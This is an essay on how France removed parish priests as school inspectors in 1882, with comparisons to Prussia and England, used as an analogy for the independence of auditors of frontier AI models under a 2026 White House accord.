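The most serious objection was that the state became judge in its own cause. It trained and appointed the teachers, approved the syllabus, employed the inspectors, and decided whether complaints about any of them were justified. The priest had been a biased inspector, but his bias was different from the ministry's, and he might report things that its own officials preferred to ignore. This objection rests on the principle of auditor independence. Anyone who cites 1882 as a precedent for independent audits has to address the fact that this principle supported the reform's defeated opponents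 more than its advocates.

### Four civics manuals

The new lessons in moral and civic instruction needed books, and choosing them soon tested the state's neutrality. Teachers in each canton met to draw up a list. A departmental commission, led by the academy inspector and staffed from the teacher-training colleges, then revised it. Some bishops urged Catholics to influence the choice, with little success. In the Jura, the departmental commission struck out the books of Catholic publishers, although two cantons had considered them.

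A parent who objected to a manual could complain to the teachers who drew up the list, but those teachers had chosen the book. The municipal school commission could not help, because a circular of 13 June 1882 denied it any right to inspect or control the teaching. A mayor or cantonal delegate could pass a complaint on, but it went to state officials. Bishops could no longer raise the complaint on the national council.

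So about twenty French bishops referred the matter to the Congregation of the Index, the Vatican body that banned books, and on 15 December 1882 it condemned four manuals. Paul Bert, who wrote the best known of them, had been education minister at the start of that year. The other three were by Gabriel Compayré, Jules Steeg and the novelist Henry Gréville, whose real name was Alice Fleury. Compayré and Steeg were republican deputies, and Steeg was also a former Protestant pastor. Without attacking neutrality itself, the bishops argued that if the government kept religious books out of public schools, it should also keep out books that undermined religion.

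Catholics had a better case against some of these books than others. Bert called religious beliefs superstitions in several places and ended his chapter on the Revolution with a mock prayer of thanks for it, which is hard to call neutral. They objected to Gréville's manual for girls largely because it never mentioned God. They objected to Steeg chiefly because he defended freedom of belief and treated religion as a private matter, which was roughly the law's position.

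The ministry was not a neutral judge of these books. The publisher of Steeg's *Instruction morale et civique* advertised that the book was on the ministry's list of 17 November 1882, that the ministry had bought copies, and that the city of Paris gave it free to its schools. The year may be a misprint for 1883, since Ferry sent teachers a list of manuals with a letter that Jolibert dates to 17 November 1883. If so, the ministry listed the book after Rome had condemned it.

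In January 1883 the government forbade priests to read the condemnation in church, relying on an old rule that papal acts needed approval from the Conseil d'État before publication in France. Five bishops defied the ban. Some priests confiscated or destroyed the manuals, and some refused first communion to children whose schools used them. In response, prefects began proceedings to suspend about 2,000 clerical salaries, but the Conseil d'État confirmed only about 500 of the suspensions. The smaller number may owe more to diplomacy than to any legal check on the government, since ministers had recently purged the Conseil of suspected clericals and Ferry was negotiating with Pope Leo XIII, who wanted to ease the conflict.

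Many of the clergy had broken a rule or put pressure on children, so the suspensions were not just punishment for criticism. But officials could easily move from punishing misconduct to punishing criticism. In 1904, according to the Archives d'Indre-et-Loire, the sub-prefect of Chinon complained about a village priest, Father Gaudron, who had allegedly called the public teacher an imbecile and refused a girl first communion unless she changed schools. The sub-prefect also objected that Gaudron had quoted crime statistics from the pulpit to compare secular schooling with that of the congregations. He asked the prefect to have the diocese move the priest and, if it refused, to stop his pay. Because priests depended on the state for their salaries, they were not very independent as outside critics of its schools.

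### What moderated the schools

Despite this, officials did restrain some schools. Officials in Eure-et-Loir allowed only the second edition of Bert's manual. The academy inspector in the Pas-de-Calais circulated no books on morality in the 1882–83 school year. Ferry warned that he would severely punish any teacher whose lessons harmed pupils' religious beliefs.

Much of the pressure for this seems to have come from parents who could move their children to another school. In Saint-Jean-de-Marcel, a village in the Tarn, only 4 of the public school's 68 pupils stayed. Conflict was milder in parts of the west, such as Brittany and the Vendée, where Catholic private schools were already well established and public teachers took care not to lose pupils to them. The academy inspector of Indre-et-Loire advised keeping a short prayer wherever dropping it abruptly would help the rival congregation's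 school, and dropping it elsewhere when the chance arose. Competition seems to have restrained this official more than any duty of neutrality did, and families with only one school within reach did not have that protection.

Serious mobilisation occurred in only about 6 per cent of communes. This suggests that most villages found the new arrangements tolerable, or at least not worth fighting over, but it doesn't show whether their schools were neutral. Nobody outside the dispute ever ruled on the four manuals. The ministry had approved at least one of them, and the Congregation of the Index was part of the Church that was complaining. Keeping the priest as inspector would not have provided an independent judge, because he would have been acting for one of the parties.

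### Ferry's letter to teachers

Ferry, prime minister again by November 1883, tried to end the dispute by writing to every public primary teacher. Jolibert's copy of the letter is dated 17 November, and the one republished by the École alsacienne is dated 27 November. In *La lettre de Jules Ferry aux instituteurs*, Ferry separated beliefs, which were personal and variable, from knowledge, which everyone needed. He assigned religious instruction to families and the Church, and moral instruction to the school. The teacher was to pass on the "good old morality" of his parents without discussing its philosophical basis.

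His practical rule was that a teacher, before offering pupils any moral precept, should ask himself whether even one father listening in class could in good faith refuse to agree with it. If so, the teacher should keep quiet, and if not, he should speak boldly.

The standard is very strict, because one honest objector in the village is enough to rule a statement out. Taken literally, it would have ruled out parts of Bert's manual, and perhaps the defence of religious freedom in Steeg's. But the father in the rule is imaginary, so the teacher decides what the father would think and whether he would object in good faith, and nobody checks the answer. Ferry gave real fathers no right to attend a lesson and named no one they could appeal to. A developer that wrote itself a demanding safety standard and then reported on its own compliance would be in much the same position.

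Ferry assured teachers that no authority imposed any manual on them. He enclosed a list of the manuals teachers had adopted that year and let them use one, several or only extracts, provided they chose from the list. He wrote that a manual was only an aid and that families would be mistaken to judge moral teaching by the book alone. This made the quarrel over manuals less important, but it also made the teaching harder for parents to check, since they could read a manual but not sit in on lessons.

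### From priests to fathers

The conflict resumed about twenty-five years later, with fathers as the complainants. In 1905 parliament had separated Church and state and ended the clergy's salaries, so the government could no longer threaten a priest's pay. Catholics no longer challenged the neutrality of public schools but insisted that the state respect it, and they now objected mainly to history books. From 1907 a Catholic association, the Société générale d'éducation et d'enseignement, encouraged fathers to form local associations and supplied them with leaflets and arguments, so that they would press the school authorities to adopt history books it considered less biased. On 12 September 1908 the Catholic press published an appeal to fathers from the bishops of France.

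These associations asked for some parental control over what public schools taught. *L'École et la Famille* (Gurnaud, 1909), by a lawyer at the Paris appeal court, treated textbooks, fathers' associations and new school bills as parts of a single crisis of the secular school. Fathers had a better claim than priests to speak for families because their own children were in the classrooms. But the Church's allies had organised the fathers and supplied their arguments, so they were not quite the independent voice that the school system lacked.

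One father, Girodet, instead sued his children's teacher, Morizot, over remarks about religion in class. In June 1908 the Tribunal des conflits, which decides whether a case belongs in the civil or the administrative courts, allowed the civil courts to hear it. This let parents take such complaints to a judge outside the school administration, an option the laws of the 1880s had not offered them. But the case concerned one teacher's remarks, and the school authorities kept control over the lists of books.

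## Were the clergy inspecting their own schools?

Ferry did not accuse priests of inspecting their own schools. Most boys' schools had a lay teacher, so the priest was an outsider and the charge would have been wrong. But nuns taught in more than half of girls' schools, and since they belonged to the same Church as the priest, the charge would have been nearly right there.

In a hypothetical commune of 1,500 people in 1880, all nominally Catholic, a lay master taught in the public boys' school and nuns taught in the public girls' school. A second order of nuns owned and ran a private girls' school for families who could pay. The priest had the right to inspect all three schools, but his connection to the teachers was different in each.

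### Priests and congregations

A parish priest answered to his bishop, while a congregation recruited, trained and posted its own members. *Congrégations féminines et « éducation populaire »* (Brejon de Lavergnée, 2017) describes how the largest women's order, the Daughters of Charity, did this from its mother house in Paris. Before sending sisters anywhere, the order signed a contract that fixed their number, pay, lodging and travel costs, and divided authority between the sisters and their hosts. In 1877 its sisters taught in 283 public schools and 227 private ones, and in 1878 it had about 9,100 of France's 130,000 nuns. Most orders were far smaller, and many village schools relied on a local community of nuns that had existed for only a few decades.

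Priests and congregations were often closer than this suggests. Around Lyon, according to *Supply and Demand*, parish priests helped create several of the smaller women's orders. They also gave money or property to 46 of 184 establishments of the Marist Brothers, a teaching order, in six departments. A priest might buy a building for the school, pay it a small annuity or leave it a legacy. If he then inspected the school, he was judging something he had helped fund.

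Bishops seldom owned schools at this time. *Le système scolaire français aux XIXe et XXe siècles*, a library guide from ICES, a Catholic college in the Vendée, explains that bishops founded few schools because religion was already on the curriculum and the clergy sat on the education councils. Bishops and priests mostly oversaw schools, while the congregations mostly taught in them.

### How common each kind of school was

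*L'instruction primaire en France au 19ème siècle* (Daures, Diebolt and colleagues, 2007) gives figures for 1876, drawn mainly from a report that Ferry sent to the president of the Republic in January 1880. The percentages here are shares of all boys' schools and of all girls' schools.

| Kind of school in 1876 | Boys' schools | Share | Girls' schools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, lay teachers | 36,399 | 86% | 9,417 | 32% |
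| Public, congregation | 3,365 | 8% | 9,840 | 34% |
| Private, lay teachers | 1,750 | 4% | 4,091 | 14% |
| Private, congregation | 907 | 2% | 5,778 | 20% |
| Total | 42,421 | 100% | 29,126 | 100% |

These numbers are approximate. Émile Levasseur, who chaired the official statistics commission, warned that such returns were often wrong in detail but gave a fair picture overall. The table has no row for mixed schools and presumably counts them as boys' schools. Daures and colleagues give a second, lower total for private schools, 10,780 instead of 12,526. The higher total is probably right, since it fits the growth they report for public boys' and girls' schools.

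The congregations had a larger share of pupils than of schools. In 1877, by Brejon de Lavergnée's figures, nuns taught 60 per cent of girls and brothers 28 per cent of boys. In public schools, nuns taught 75 per cent of the girls, although they ran only about half of the girls' schools. If boys and girls attended in roughly equal numbers, the congregations taught more than 40 per cent of all pupils.

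The congregations' share of schools had also grown. Between 1850 and 1876 the number of schools they ran nearly doubled, from 10,312 to 19,890, while the number of private lay schools fell by more than half. So while priests were inspectors under the Falloux law, schools run by fellow servants of the Church became much more common. In about ten departments, including the Loire, the Rhône and Ille-et-Vilaine, congregations ran more than half of all schools.

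By 1882 France had 75,635 primary schools and 5.3 million pupils, not counting nursery schools, according to official statistics reproduced in the *Report upon State Education*, a New Zealand survey. The proportions may have shifted a little since 1876, but probably not enough to change the contrast between boys' and girls' schools.

### The lay master's school

In the imagined commune, the priest did not own the boys' school, employ the master or pay him. The commune provided the building, the prefect appointed the master, and a state inspector visited. The law of 1882 ended the priest's role in inspection, which removed an outside overseer whom the master's employers had not chosen.

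An outside inspector can still have an interest in the result. The master taught a catechism that the Church had written, so a priest who checked those lessons was partly checking how his own side's material was used. And if religious brothers had opened a private boys' school nearby, the priest might have been pleased to see the master lose pupils. Similarly, an AI company that audited a competitor's model would have plenty of expertise but also a motive to find fault. That rivalry is a good reason to keep the company off the audit, but it is a different problem from self-inspection.

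Some lay schoolmistresses had closer ties to the Church because nuns had trained them. *Supply and Demand* notes that congregations ran most of the training colleges for women. But the priest employed neither the schoolmistresses nor the schoolmasters, and he did not own the 5,841 private schools with lay teachers, which were small businesses that he inspected as an outsider.

### The nuns' public school

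The commune also provided the building for the public girls' school and paid the teachers, who came from a congregation. Historians' accounts differ on who issued the letter of obedience, which the Assemblée nationale had accepted in 1850 in place of a nun's teaching certificate. It was the order's superiors according to Brejon de Lavergnée, but the bishop according to ICES. If the bishop issued it, he was certifying teachers whom he could later help to judge as a member of the departmental council. The superiors more likely issued it, at least in a large order run from Paris, though a bishop may have had some say in small local ones.

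The Church vouched for its own teachers, and their standard was uneven. Until the 1880s only about 15 per cent of the Daughters of Charity had a teaching certificate when they joined. Of 104 novices whose records Brejon de Lavergnée sampled for 1855, about a quarter read or wrote poorly. The order used some judgement, tending to send the weakest to nursery schools, but no outside examiner had to approve its decisions.

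The order also inspected its own houses, and its registers for 1855 to 1862 record 488 visits in France. The reports could be blunt. In January 1856 a visitor to the parish of Saint-Médard in Paris wrote that one sister managed her pupils well, but that the sister in charge of the second class was educated and did not like children. The report lists twelve sisters and includes an assessment of each except the superior, Rosalie Rendu. An AI developer's internal evaluations can be just as frank, but they have the same weakness, because the organisation decides what to assess and who reads the results.

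State inspectors were a more independent check, and they had some effect. In 1834 the order's superior, Marie Boulet, told her sisters to resist inspectors who wanted grammar, arithmetic or geography taught to poor girls. She wrote that parents who wanted a more refined education could send their daughters elsewhere. But by 1844 the order's manual required writing and mathematics in the middle class, and in the lowest class too if the inspectors insisted. The manual also warned against rivalry between sisters who wanted their pupils to impress the inspector, so they evidently took his visits seriously. A priest whose main concern was the catechism had much less reason to press for arithmetic.

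The clergy came close to inspecting their own schools. The Church supplied the teachers, vouched for their ability, inspected their lessons through the priest, and helped to judge the teachers through the bishop's seats on the departmental council. However, the priest did not command the nuns and was only one of several inspectors. The nearest business equivalent would be a company audited by another firm in the same parent group. The two firms may have separate managers and accounts, but a bad audit hurts both.

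The law of 1882 did separate the inspector from the people inspected in this school, since the nuns went on teaching while the priest could no longer inspect them. But the Church kept some part in judging them until the Goblet law of 1886, which also ordered public schools to replace nuns.

### The nuns' private school

The second order of nuns owned its school, chose the teachers and set the fees. It had never held a public right of inspection, so the change in 1882, which took that right from the priest, did not affect it. The nuns kept their own internal visitors and remained under the same narrow state inspection.

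The school therefore kept the same owner but lost one of its official inspectors. A similar law for AI might stop an industry association from inspecting its members' models, while each member continued to build and test its own. That could be worth doing if the association was a lenient inspector, but it would not change the companies' own powers.

Catholic schools also kept most of their pupils. *Can public policies lower religiosity?*, a study of enrolment in Catholic primary schools between 1878 and 1902, concludes that higher public spending on education had no substantial effect on enrolment and that compulsory schooling reduced it only slightly. The study does not test the effect of inspection, but it suggests that the Church remained a major provider of schooling long after it lost its role in school inspection.

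The bishops also took over Catholic private schools, which ICES dates mainly to the years after the Goblet law and after a 1904 law that banned congregations from teaching. In 1908 the Church adopted a charter for its diocesan schools, with rules on teachers, pay and textbooks. Diocesan directors checked the religious teaching and made sure the schools obeyed the law. The bishops now controlled schools and inspected them internally, so they were far more like an AI developer than they had been in 1880.

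The Falloux law allowed outright self-inspection in one case. A priest could teach without a certificate, and nothing in the law stopped him from inspecting a school he ran himself. There were probably few of these, since lay owners and congregations ran most private schools.

### The Church's roles and the developer's

This table sets the roles in the imagined commune before 1882 beside those of a developer that keeps its model on its own computers.

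| Role | Lay master's school | Nuns' public school | Nuns' private school | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Commune | Commune | Congregation | Developer |
| Operator | Lay master | Nuns | Nuns | Developer |
| Supplier of staff | State, through the prefect | Congregation | Congregation | Developer |
| Writer of rules | State, with the Church for religion | State and congregation | Congregation, within the law | Developer, within the law |
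| Inspector | State, delegates, mayor and priest | State, delegates, mayor and priest | State, delegates, mayor and priest, with a narrower scope | Developer's own testers and any outside auditors |

The developer most resembles a congregation that owned a private school. Like the congregation, it supplies the people who run what it owns, writes most of the working rules and carries out its own internal checks. But in 1882 parliament removed the parish priest, whom the developer resembles least. He had none of these roles at the lay master's school and came only to inspect it.

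A developer with a seat on the body that audits its model would hold all five roles at once. Nobody in the imagined commune did, and in France perhaps only a priest who ran his own school came close. The developer's conflict of interest would be clearer than that of most of the clergy, so anyone who wants to exclude developers has a different argument from the one Ferry had against the priests, and a stronger one.

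The objection to this is that the Church was a single regulated party despite its internal divisions, because priests and nuns shared a faith and an interest in keeping Catholic schools full. This is persuasive for schools run by congregations, since a shared interest can bias an inspector as much as a shared employer can. But it does not apply to lay masters, who did not work for the Church.

In 1876, lay teachers ran 72 per cent of all schools (90 per cent of boys' schools and 46 per cent of girls' schools). In those schools, the reform removed one outside authority and gave the others, chiefly the state and the mayor, more control. In the remaining 28 per cent, mostly girls' schools run by religious orders, it removed an inspector allied with the teachers.

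## How were the clergy replaced as inspectors?

In March 1882, Parliament could end village priests' right of inspection at once, without looking for successors, because the French state had employed its own primary inspectors for 47 years and had enough of them to visit every school. It took longer to remove the brothers and nuns who taught in public schools, because France did not yet have enough qualified lay teachers to replace them. Prussia and England also took control of inspection from the churches in the early 1870s. Prussia kept many clergymen on as agents of the state, while England had let its two archbishops veto the inspectors of Anglican schools for the previous thirty years.

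### From 85 inspectors to 467

Priests had inspected schools for so long partly because the state had nobody else to send. *L'évaluation des maîtres des écoles primaires* (Ferrier, 1999) reports that before the Revolution of 1789 the central government played almost no part in the schooling of the poor and knew little about it. The Church had someone in every parish, and few people disputed its competence.

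The *Ordonnance du 26 février 1835* created the primary inspectors. One modern editor of the text considers the inspectors' reports a more reliable guide to the schools than the proceedings of the local committees.

At first the job was too large for one inspector. Alexandre Carlier, the first inspector of the Nord, had 1,490 schools in 659 communes and no assistant until 1838. According to Condette, he set out from Douai on 23 November 1835 and had visited 287 schools, about one in five, by 28 May 1836. His superiors reprimanded him for missing the rest. He also lost money on the work. Over one stretch of 19 days, he spent 431 francs but could claim only 120.

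There were 85 inspectors in 1835, 201 in 1842 and 223 in 1850. The last two figures include deputies, whose posts the Falloux law then abolished. The corps had 297 members in 1865, 467 in 1882, and still 467 in 1913. The state had therefore expanded the corps before the priests lost their inspection rights, and did not enlarge it afterwards to replace them.

In 1882 each inspector had about 162 primary schools, so he could now realistically visit every one each year. Around 1914 an inspector might do 400 inspections a year, sometimes five or six in a day, which left about an hour for each teacher. Even so, he could probably judge a lesson better than most priests.

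Schools had also become easier to inspect. The 1882 syllabus set out what each class should learn, and from August 1884 pupils kept a monthly exercise book, which Ferrier regards as better evidence of their progress than anything on the classroom wall. In an hour, an inspector who didn't know the school could compare a class with a national standard and read months of its work. The same number of inspectors would have learned much less without the syllabus and exercise books.

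### Teachers inspecting teachers

The early inspectors knew little about primary schools. Rouet (2000), in *FERRIER (Jean)*, a review of Ferrier's history of the inspectorate, notes that most of the men appointed in 1835 came from universities and lycées (state secondary schools), and fewer than 6 per cent were schoolmasters. Rouet argues that in many regions only the local authorities then knew what primary schools were like. If Rouet is right, the priest was a better-informed inspector than the first officials sent to work alongside him.

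By 1865 primary teachers had moved into the inspectorate in large numbers. Ferrier suggests this was because people with university degrees could find better-paid work elsewhere, an explanation Rouet finds interesting. If Ferrier is right, the state came to rely on teachers to inspect their own profession partly because it paid too little to attract anyone else.

A priest had needed no qualification to inspect schools other than holding his parish. Under article 10 of the Goblet law, primary inspectors needed a certificate of aptitude for inspection. The article left the conditions for the certificate to regulations debated in the national education council, where public educators had a large majority. Candidates were already competing for inspectors' posts by 1882, so the article probably gave legal force to an existing practice. The requirement limited political patronage, because a minister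 could not make a friend an inspector unless the friend had the certificate.

Men from the profession became inspectors much more readily than women did. A decree of 23 December 1882 let women compete for posts inspecting girls' and nursery schools, but male inspectors were mostly hostile to them. An 1891 decree barred women from boys' schools and the municipal school commissions. Condette recounts that in 1911 the primary inspector of Périgueux was still arguing in a teachers' journal that a woman would lack authority with town councils. Most girls' schools therefore continued to have male inspectors.

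Professional inspectors also gained authority at the expense of the cantonal delegates. In 1854 the education minister, Hippolyte Fortoul, wanted delegates to question pupils and rank them in religion, reading, writing and arithmetic, and some departments followed this practice for decades. A decree of 18 January 1887 limited delegates to inspecting the premises, equipment, hygiene and the pupils' appearance and behaviour, and barred them from judging the teaching. Ferrier presents this as a victory for the teachers who attacked the delegates at a congress in Paris that year. The congress can't have caused the decree, because it met nearly eight months later, in September, but earlier complaints may have.

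The congress declared that teachers had full confidence in primary inspectors but not in most delegates. The inspectors may have earned this trust by being fair and knowing their subject. Teachers may also have preferred to be judged by people who had once done the same job, which is a less reassuring reason to trust an inspector.

### Who the inspectors answered to

The certificate made inspectors more competent but not independent. From 1835 they took instructions from the rector and the prefect. Article 10 of the Goblet law let the education minister fix their districts, duties, grades, travel expenses and promotion. The minister who ran the public schools therefore controlled the careers and much of the working life of their inspectors.

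The inspectors also took over some of the priest's role in monitoring teachers' private conduct. They assessed a teacher's dress, character, morals, political opinions and local ties, as well as his lessons. Condette notes that the standard report form of 1862 went to the inspector's superiors and not to the teacher. Teachers were not allowed to see their reports until a circular of 1894.

Inspectors also had duties that might be awkward for an auditor. They led the conferences at which teachers learned new methods, sat on the examining boards of the training colleges, and advised on promotions. An inspector who criticised a lesson might be criticising a method he had recommended. Combining advice with inspection probably improved teaching, but it gave inspectors a reason to judge their own advice favourably.

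Superiors could also disregard what inspectors found. In 1843 the bishop of Rennes demanded the removal of Charles-Marie Zévort, who taught philosophy at the city's college. Inspectors general listened to his lessons and concluded that the complaints were unfounded. Zévort was nonetheless on leave in September 1844 and in a new post at Metz two years later. The inspectors had apparently judged him honestly but had no power over the decision.

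In Valhuon, a village in the Pas-de-Calais, the inspectors protected a teacher more successfully. In December 1890 a letter in the name of ten fathers asked the prefect to replace the schoolmaster, François Châtelet, for teaching badly and overcharging for supplies. A second letter accused him of leaving unruly pupils outside in freezing weather. The primary inspector found that several signatures were false, that many of the real signatories' children often missed school or did not attend at all, and that the unruly boys had stood in the cloakroom. Châtelet was also the church singer and sacristan, and a town councillor who had trained for the priesthood wanted those posts.

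The inspector's account is detailed and believable, and an overseer who depended on the village might have given in. But a state official had cleared a state employee after another state official investigated. If the fathers had been right, they would have had to persuade the same officials.

Local ties were another risk. More than half of the first inspectors served in the department where they were born or lived. This was useful in Brittany, where an inspector who spoke no Breton could do little in many communes, but it also exposed inspectors to influence from neighbours and old friends. The government did not forbid primary inspectors to serve in their home department until 1910.

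According to Rouet's summary, Ferrier argues that from the 1830s to Ferry's time the state used the inspectors to establish its authority over schools and limit the Church's power there. Rouet objects that Ferrier, a former academy inspector, used almost no local sources, so the everyday conflict between inspectors and villagers is less certain than it appears in official papers. Neither historian treats the inspectors as neutral. The state had built up the corps as a rival to the Church, and in 1882 it gave these inspectors a larger share of the inspection work.

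### Lay teachers before secular staffing

Replacing the teachers took longer. The republican deputy Paul Bert promoted a law of 9 August 1879 that required every department to have a training college for women as well as one for men within four years. Men's colleges were already common, so the main task was to train women. The state also opened national colleges to train the staff of the departmental colleges, at Fontenay-aux-Roses for women in 1880 and at Saint-Cloud for men in 1882.

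A law of 16 June 1881 then made the state teaching certificate compulsory in public and private primary schools. It abolished the substitutes that the Falloux law had accepted, including a nun's letter of obedience and the title of minister of religion. A nun who passed the examination could go on teaching, because the law did not exclude anyone for belonging to the Church. Parliament could therefore see how many nuns passed before deciding whether to replace them all.

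Article 17 of the Goblet law of 1886 reserved teaching in public schools for lay staff, but article 18 delayed its effect. A department had to stop appointing brothers or nuns only after a training college under the law of 1879 had been working there for four years. The college course lasted three years, so by then at least one group of students should have qualified. The article names men's and women's colleges separately, and presumably each governed appointments of its own sex.

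Boys' schools had to complete the change within five years, by the end of October 1891. The law set no date for girls' schools, where nuns already in post could stay. This was very likely because congregations had been running almost three times as many public schools for girls as for boys, and a five-year limit would have required thousands of new schoolmistresses from colleges that had only recently opened.

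The four-year condition gave local opponents a reason to delay, because a department that opened its women's college late could keep appointing nuns for longer. Parliament had tried to prevent this in 1879 by giving departments a deadline for opening the colleges.

Some communes also faced legal claims. Donors had left them money or buildings on condition that they keep a religious school, and the donors' heirs might want the gifts back once lay teachers arrived. Article 19 barred such claims unless they were filed within two years of the official publication of the order that secularised or closed the school.

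Parliament removed priests as inspectors without comparable conditions. The state already had enough other inspectors, whereas removing the nuns in 1882 would have left classrooms without teachers. Whether to exclude AI developers from audits in the same way therefore depends on whether enough capable auditors already exist. If they don't, a phased rule like article 18 might fit better.

### Prussia kept its clerical inspectors

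Prussia, the largest German state, passed its School Supervision Act on 11 March 1872, during Otto von Bismarck's conflict with the Catholic Church, the *Kulturkampf*. Bismarck also suspected priests in Polish-speaking districts of using the schools to hold back the German language. The Act put all public and private schools under state supervision, and everyone who supervised a school now acted for the state. The state alone appointed local and district inspectors. If an inspector did the work unpaid or alongside another job, the state could withdraw his commission at any time.

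That description fitted the parish clergy, whom the Act did not exclude. A village pastor who had inspected the school as part of his office could continue, but now under a government commission. In the 1870s the authorities replaced many Catholic priests whom they distrusted, while Protestant pastors mostly kept their role. The conflict later eased, and clergymen continued to serve as local inspectors until the revolution of 1918. Prussia abolished the local inspectorates in 1919, 47 years after the Act. That same year, the new German constitution required full-time, professionally trained officials to supervise schools.

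Cost was probably the main reason the clergy stayed on as local inspectors. Every parish already had an educated clergyman who would inspect for little or nothing, while a professional would have needed a salary. The government instead appointed growing numbers of full-time district inspectors, and with professionals at that level it could tolerate amateurs below. Most elementary schools also remained either Protestant or Catholic, and conservatives wanted the clergy to stay close to the schools. Schoolteachers resented the arrangement, and their associations campaigned for inspectors from their own profession.

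The Prussian Act ended the churches' control over appointments, but a pastor who served as an inspector still had an interest in how the school taught religion. He had also become easier to silence, because the government could withdraw his commission at any time without proving that he had inspected badly.

### England gave the archbishops a veto

The British government began to pay grants towards school buildings in 1833. It had no inspectors, so it asked two charities whether applicants deserved the money: the National Society, which was Anglican, and the British and Foreign School Society, whose supporters were mainly Protestants outside the Church of England. These societies were assessing the kind of schools they themselves promoted. In a lecture included in the Department of Education and Science's *Public Education in England 1839-1989* (1990), the historian Peter Gosden points out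 that nothing in this system ensured sound teaching or even the upkeep of the buildings.

In 1839 a new education committee of the Privy Council, the body through which ministers act in the monarch's name, made the right of inspection a condition of every grant. That December it appointed the Anglican clergyman John Allen and the barrister Seymour Tremenheere as its first two inspectors. The National Society opposed state inspection and at first refused grants on those terms.

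The two sides settled in July 1840, in an agreement known as the Concordat. The government would consult the archbishop of Canterbury or York, depending on the province, before choosing an inspector for Anglican schools, and would appoint nobody without his consent. If the archbishop later withdrew his consent, the inspector lost his authority. The archbishops also drew up the inspectors' instructions on religious teaching and received copies of their reports. The archbishop of Canterbury told the House of Lords that the appointment of inspectors had been the chief difficulty and that it had been overcome (Hansard, *HL Deb 16 July 1840 vol 55 cc753-4*).

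The inspectors were public officials, but the Church could block their appointment or dismiss them later. An inspector who wanted to keep his post therefore had good reason to stay on good terms with the archbishop. In return, the government gained entry to schools that could otherwise have refused both the grant and the inspector. Other denominations later won a similar say over the inspectors of their own schools, and inspectors for different denominations might travel to the same town to visit neighbouring schools.

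The *Elementary Education Act 1870* ended this arrangement for public elementary schools, which included church schools receiving the annual grant. Section 7 opened each school at all times to "any of Her Majesty's inspectors", regardless of the inspector's religion or the archbishop's opinion of him, so the churches lost their influence over who inspected their schools. The section also narrowed the inspection by removing religious teaching from the inspector's duties and barring him from examining pupils in it.

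Church schools could still arrange their own inspections, so a diocese could go on examining children on the catechism. Under section 76, the managers of a voluntary school (one not provided by the elected local school board) could choose another inspector to examine religion and other subjects on up to two days a year. They had to give 14 days' notice, and children whose parents had withdrawn them from religious lessons could stay at home.

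If a school refused entry to inspectors during the Act's survey of school places, the Education Department left it out of the count of efficient schools in the district (section 72). The district might then appear to have too few places, which could lead to a school board with power to open a competing school. This was probably a worse prospect for the managers of a church school than a French fine.

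The rules in section 60 for auditing a school board's accounts are closer to modern ideas of auditor independence than anything in the French laws. The board paid its auditor but could not choose him. The job went to the official who already audited spending on poor relief in the area, and the Poor Law Board, a separate government body, set his pay. He could demand documents and make board members repay improper spending, and any local ratepayer could attend and object to the accounts. These rules covered only money, and school inspectors remained responsible for examining teaching.

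In England, the churches kept a role in running schools. When counties and large towns took over the school boards' work under an Act of 1902, they had to form education committees that included people from outside the council. Lancashire gave three places to the Church of England, two to the Free Churches and one to Roman Catholics, as Gosden notes in the Department of Education and Science volume. France had taken away the churches' seats on its local education bodies sixteen years earlier.

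### Removal, commission and veto

| | France from 1882 | Prussia, 1872 to 1918–19 | England, 1840 to 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Removal | Retention under state commission | Veto over appointments |
| Who appointed inspectors | The state | The state | The government, with an archbishop's consent for Anglican schools |
| Could parish clergy inspect as such? | No | Yes, if the state commissioned them | Only if the government appointed them |
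| What the churches kept | Internal checks in their own private schools | Clergymen among the local inspectors | Power to block or remove an inspector |

For AI, removal would mean keeping a developer's staff off the body that audits its models. Under the Prussian design, a regulator would deputise some of the developer's engineers to inspect on its behalf, and could revoke the role at any time. Under the English design, the audit team would include no employees of the developer, but the regulator would need the developer's consent to each auditor.

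The veto may be the least independent of the three arrangements, though it looks the most independent. Under the Prussian design, everyone could see which inspectors were clergymen and treat their reports accordingly. An English inspector might be a layman paid from public funds, but he had a conflict of interest because an archbishop could end his appointment. That power could have influenced him even if the archbishop never used it, and readers of his reports would have had no way to tell.

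Prussia's compromise saved salaries, and England's got inspectors into schools that the state had no power to enter. France needed neither compromise in 1882, because it had paid for its inspectors over several decades and the law already punished schools that refused them. The Church of England could demand a veto in 1840 because its schools could do without the grant. By 1870 many of them relied on the grant, so the Church's threat to refuse inspection had lost much of its force.

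## Who audits frontier AI models now, and what do developers control?

In England, the government proposed school inspectors and the archbishops could veto them. Many AI developers have more control than the archbishops did, because they choose their own auditors. How much more depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the standard, who grants access to the model, who may publish the findings, and who can act on a bad result. As of December 2026, these arrangements differ between the United States, Britain and the European Union, and only the EU has given a public body the legal power to test a frontier model against its developer's wishes.

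### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The two-page text describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

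Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. The company also has a large say in the standard, because the auditor examines controls that the company designed. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A model could pass that test and still be dangerous if its designers intended the wrong thing. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This might raise standards at the weakest of the six companies, but the six would still be setting the terms of their own audits.

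The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so it gives an auditor no legal right to see anything the company would rather not show. The auditor's contract presumably determines whether it may publish its findings. A bad verdict goes to the board committee, which has real power because a board, unlike an evaluator, can dismiss a chief executive. But directors answer mainly to the company and its shareholders, and they may hesitate to hold back a profitable model.

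Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different audits. In one example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and reports favourably, and customers mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. Stricter rules would probably bring business to accredited firms like Schellman, but the objection is sound. Inspection of French private schools was also narrow, but parliament had set its limits, whereas under the accord a company can settle the limits of an audit with the firm it is paying.

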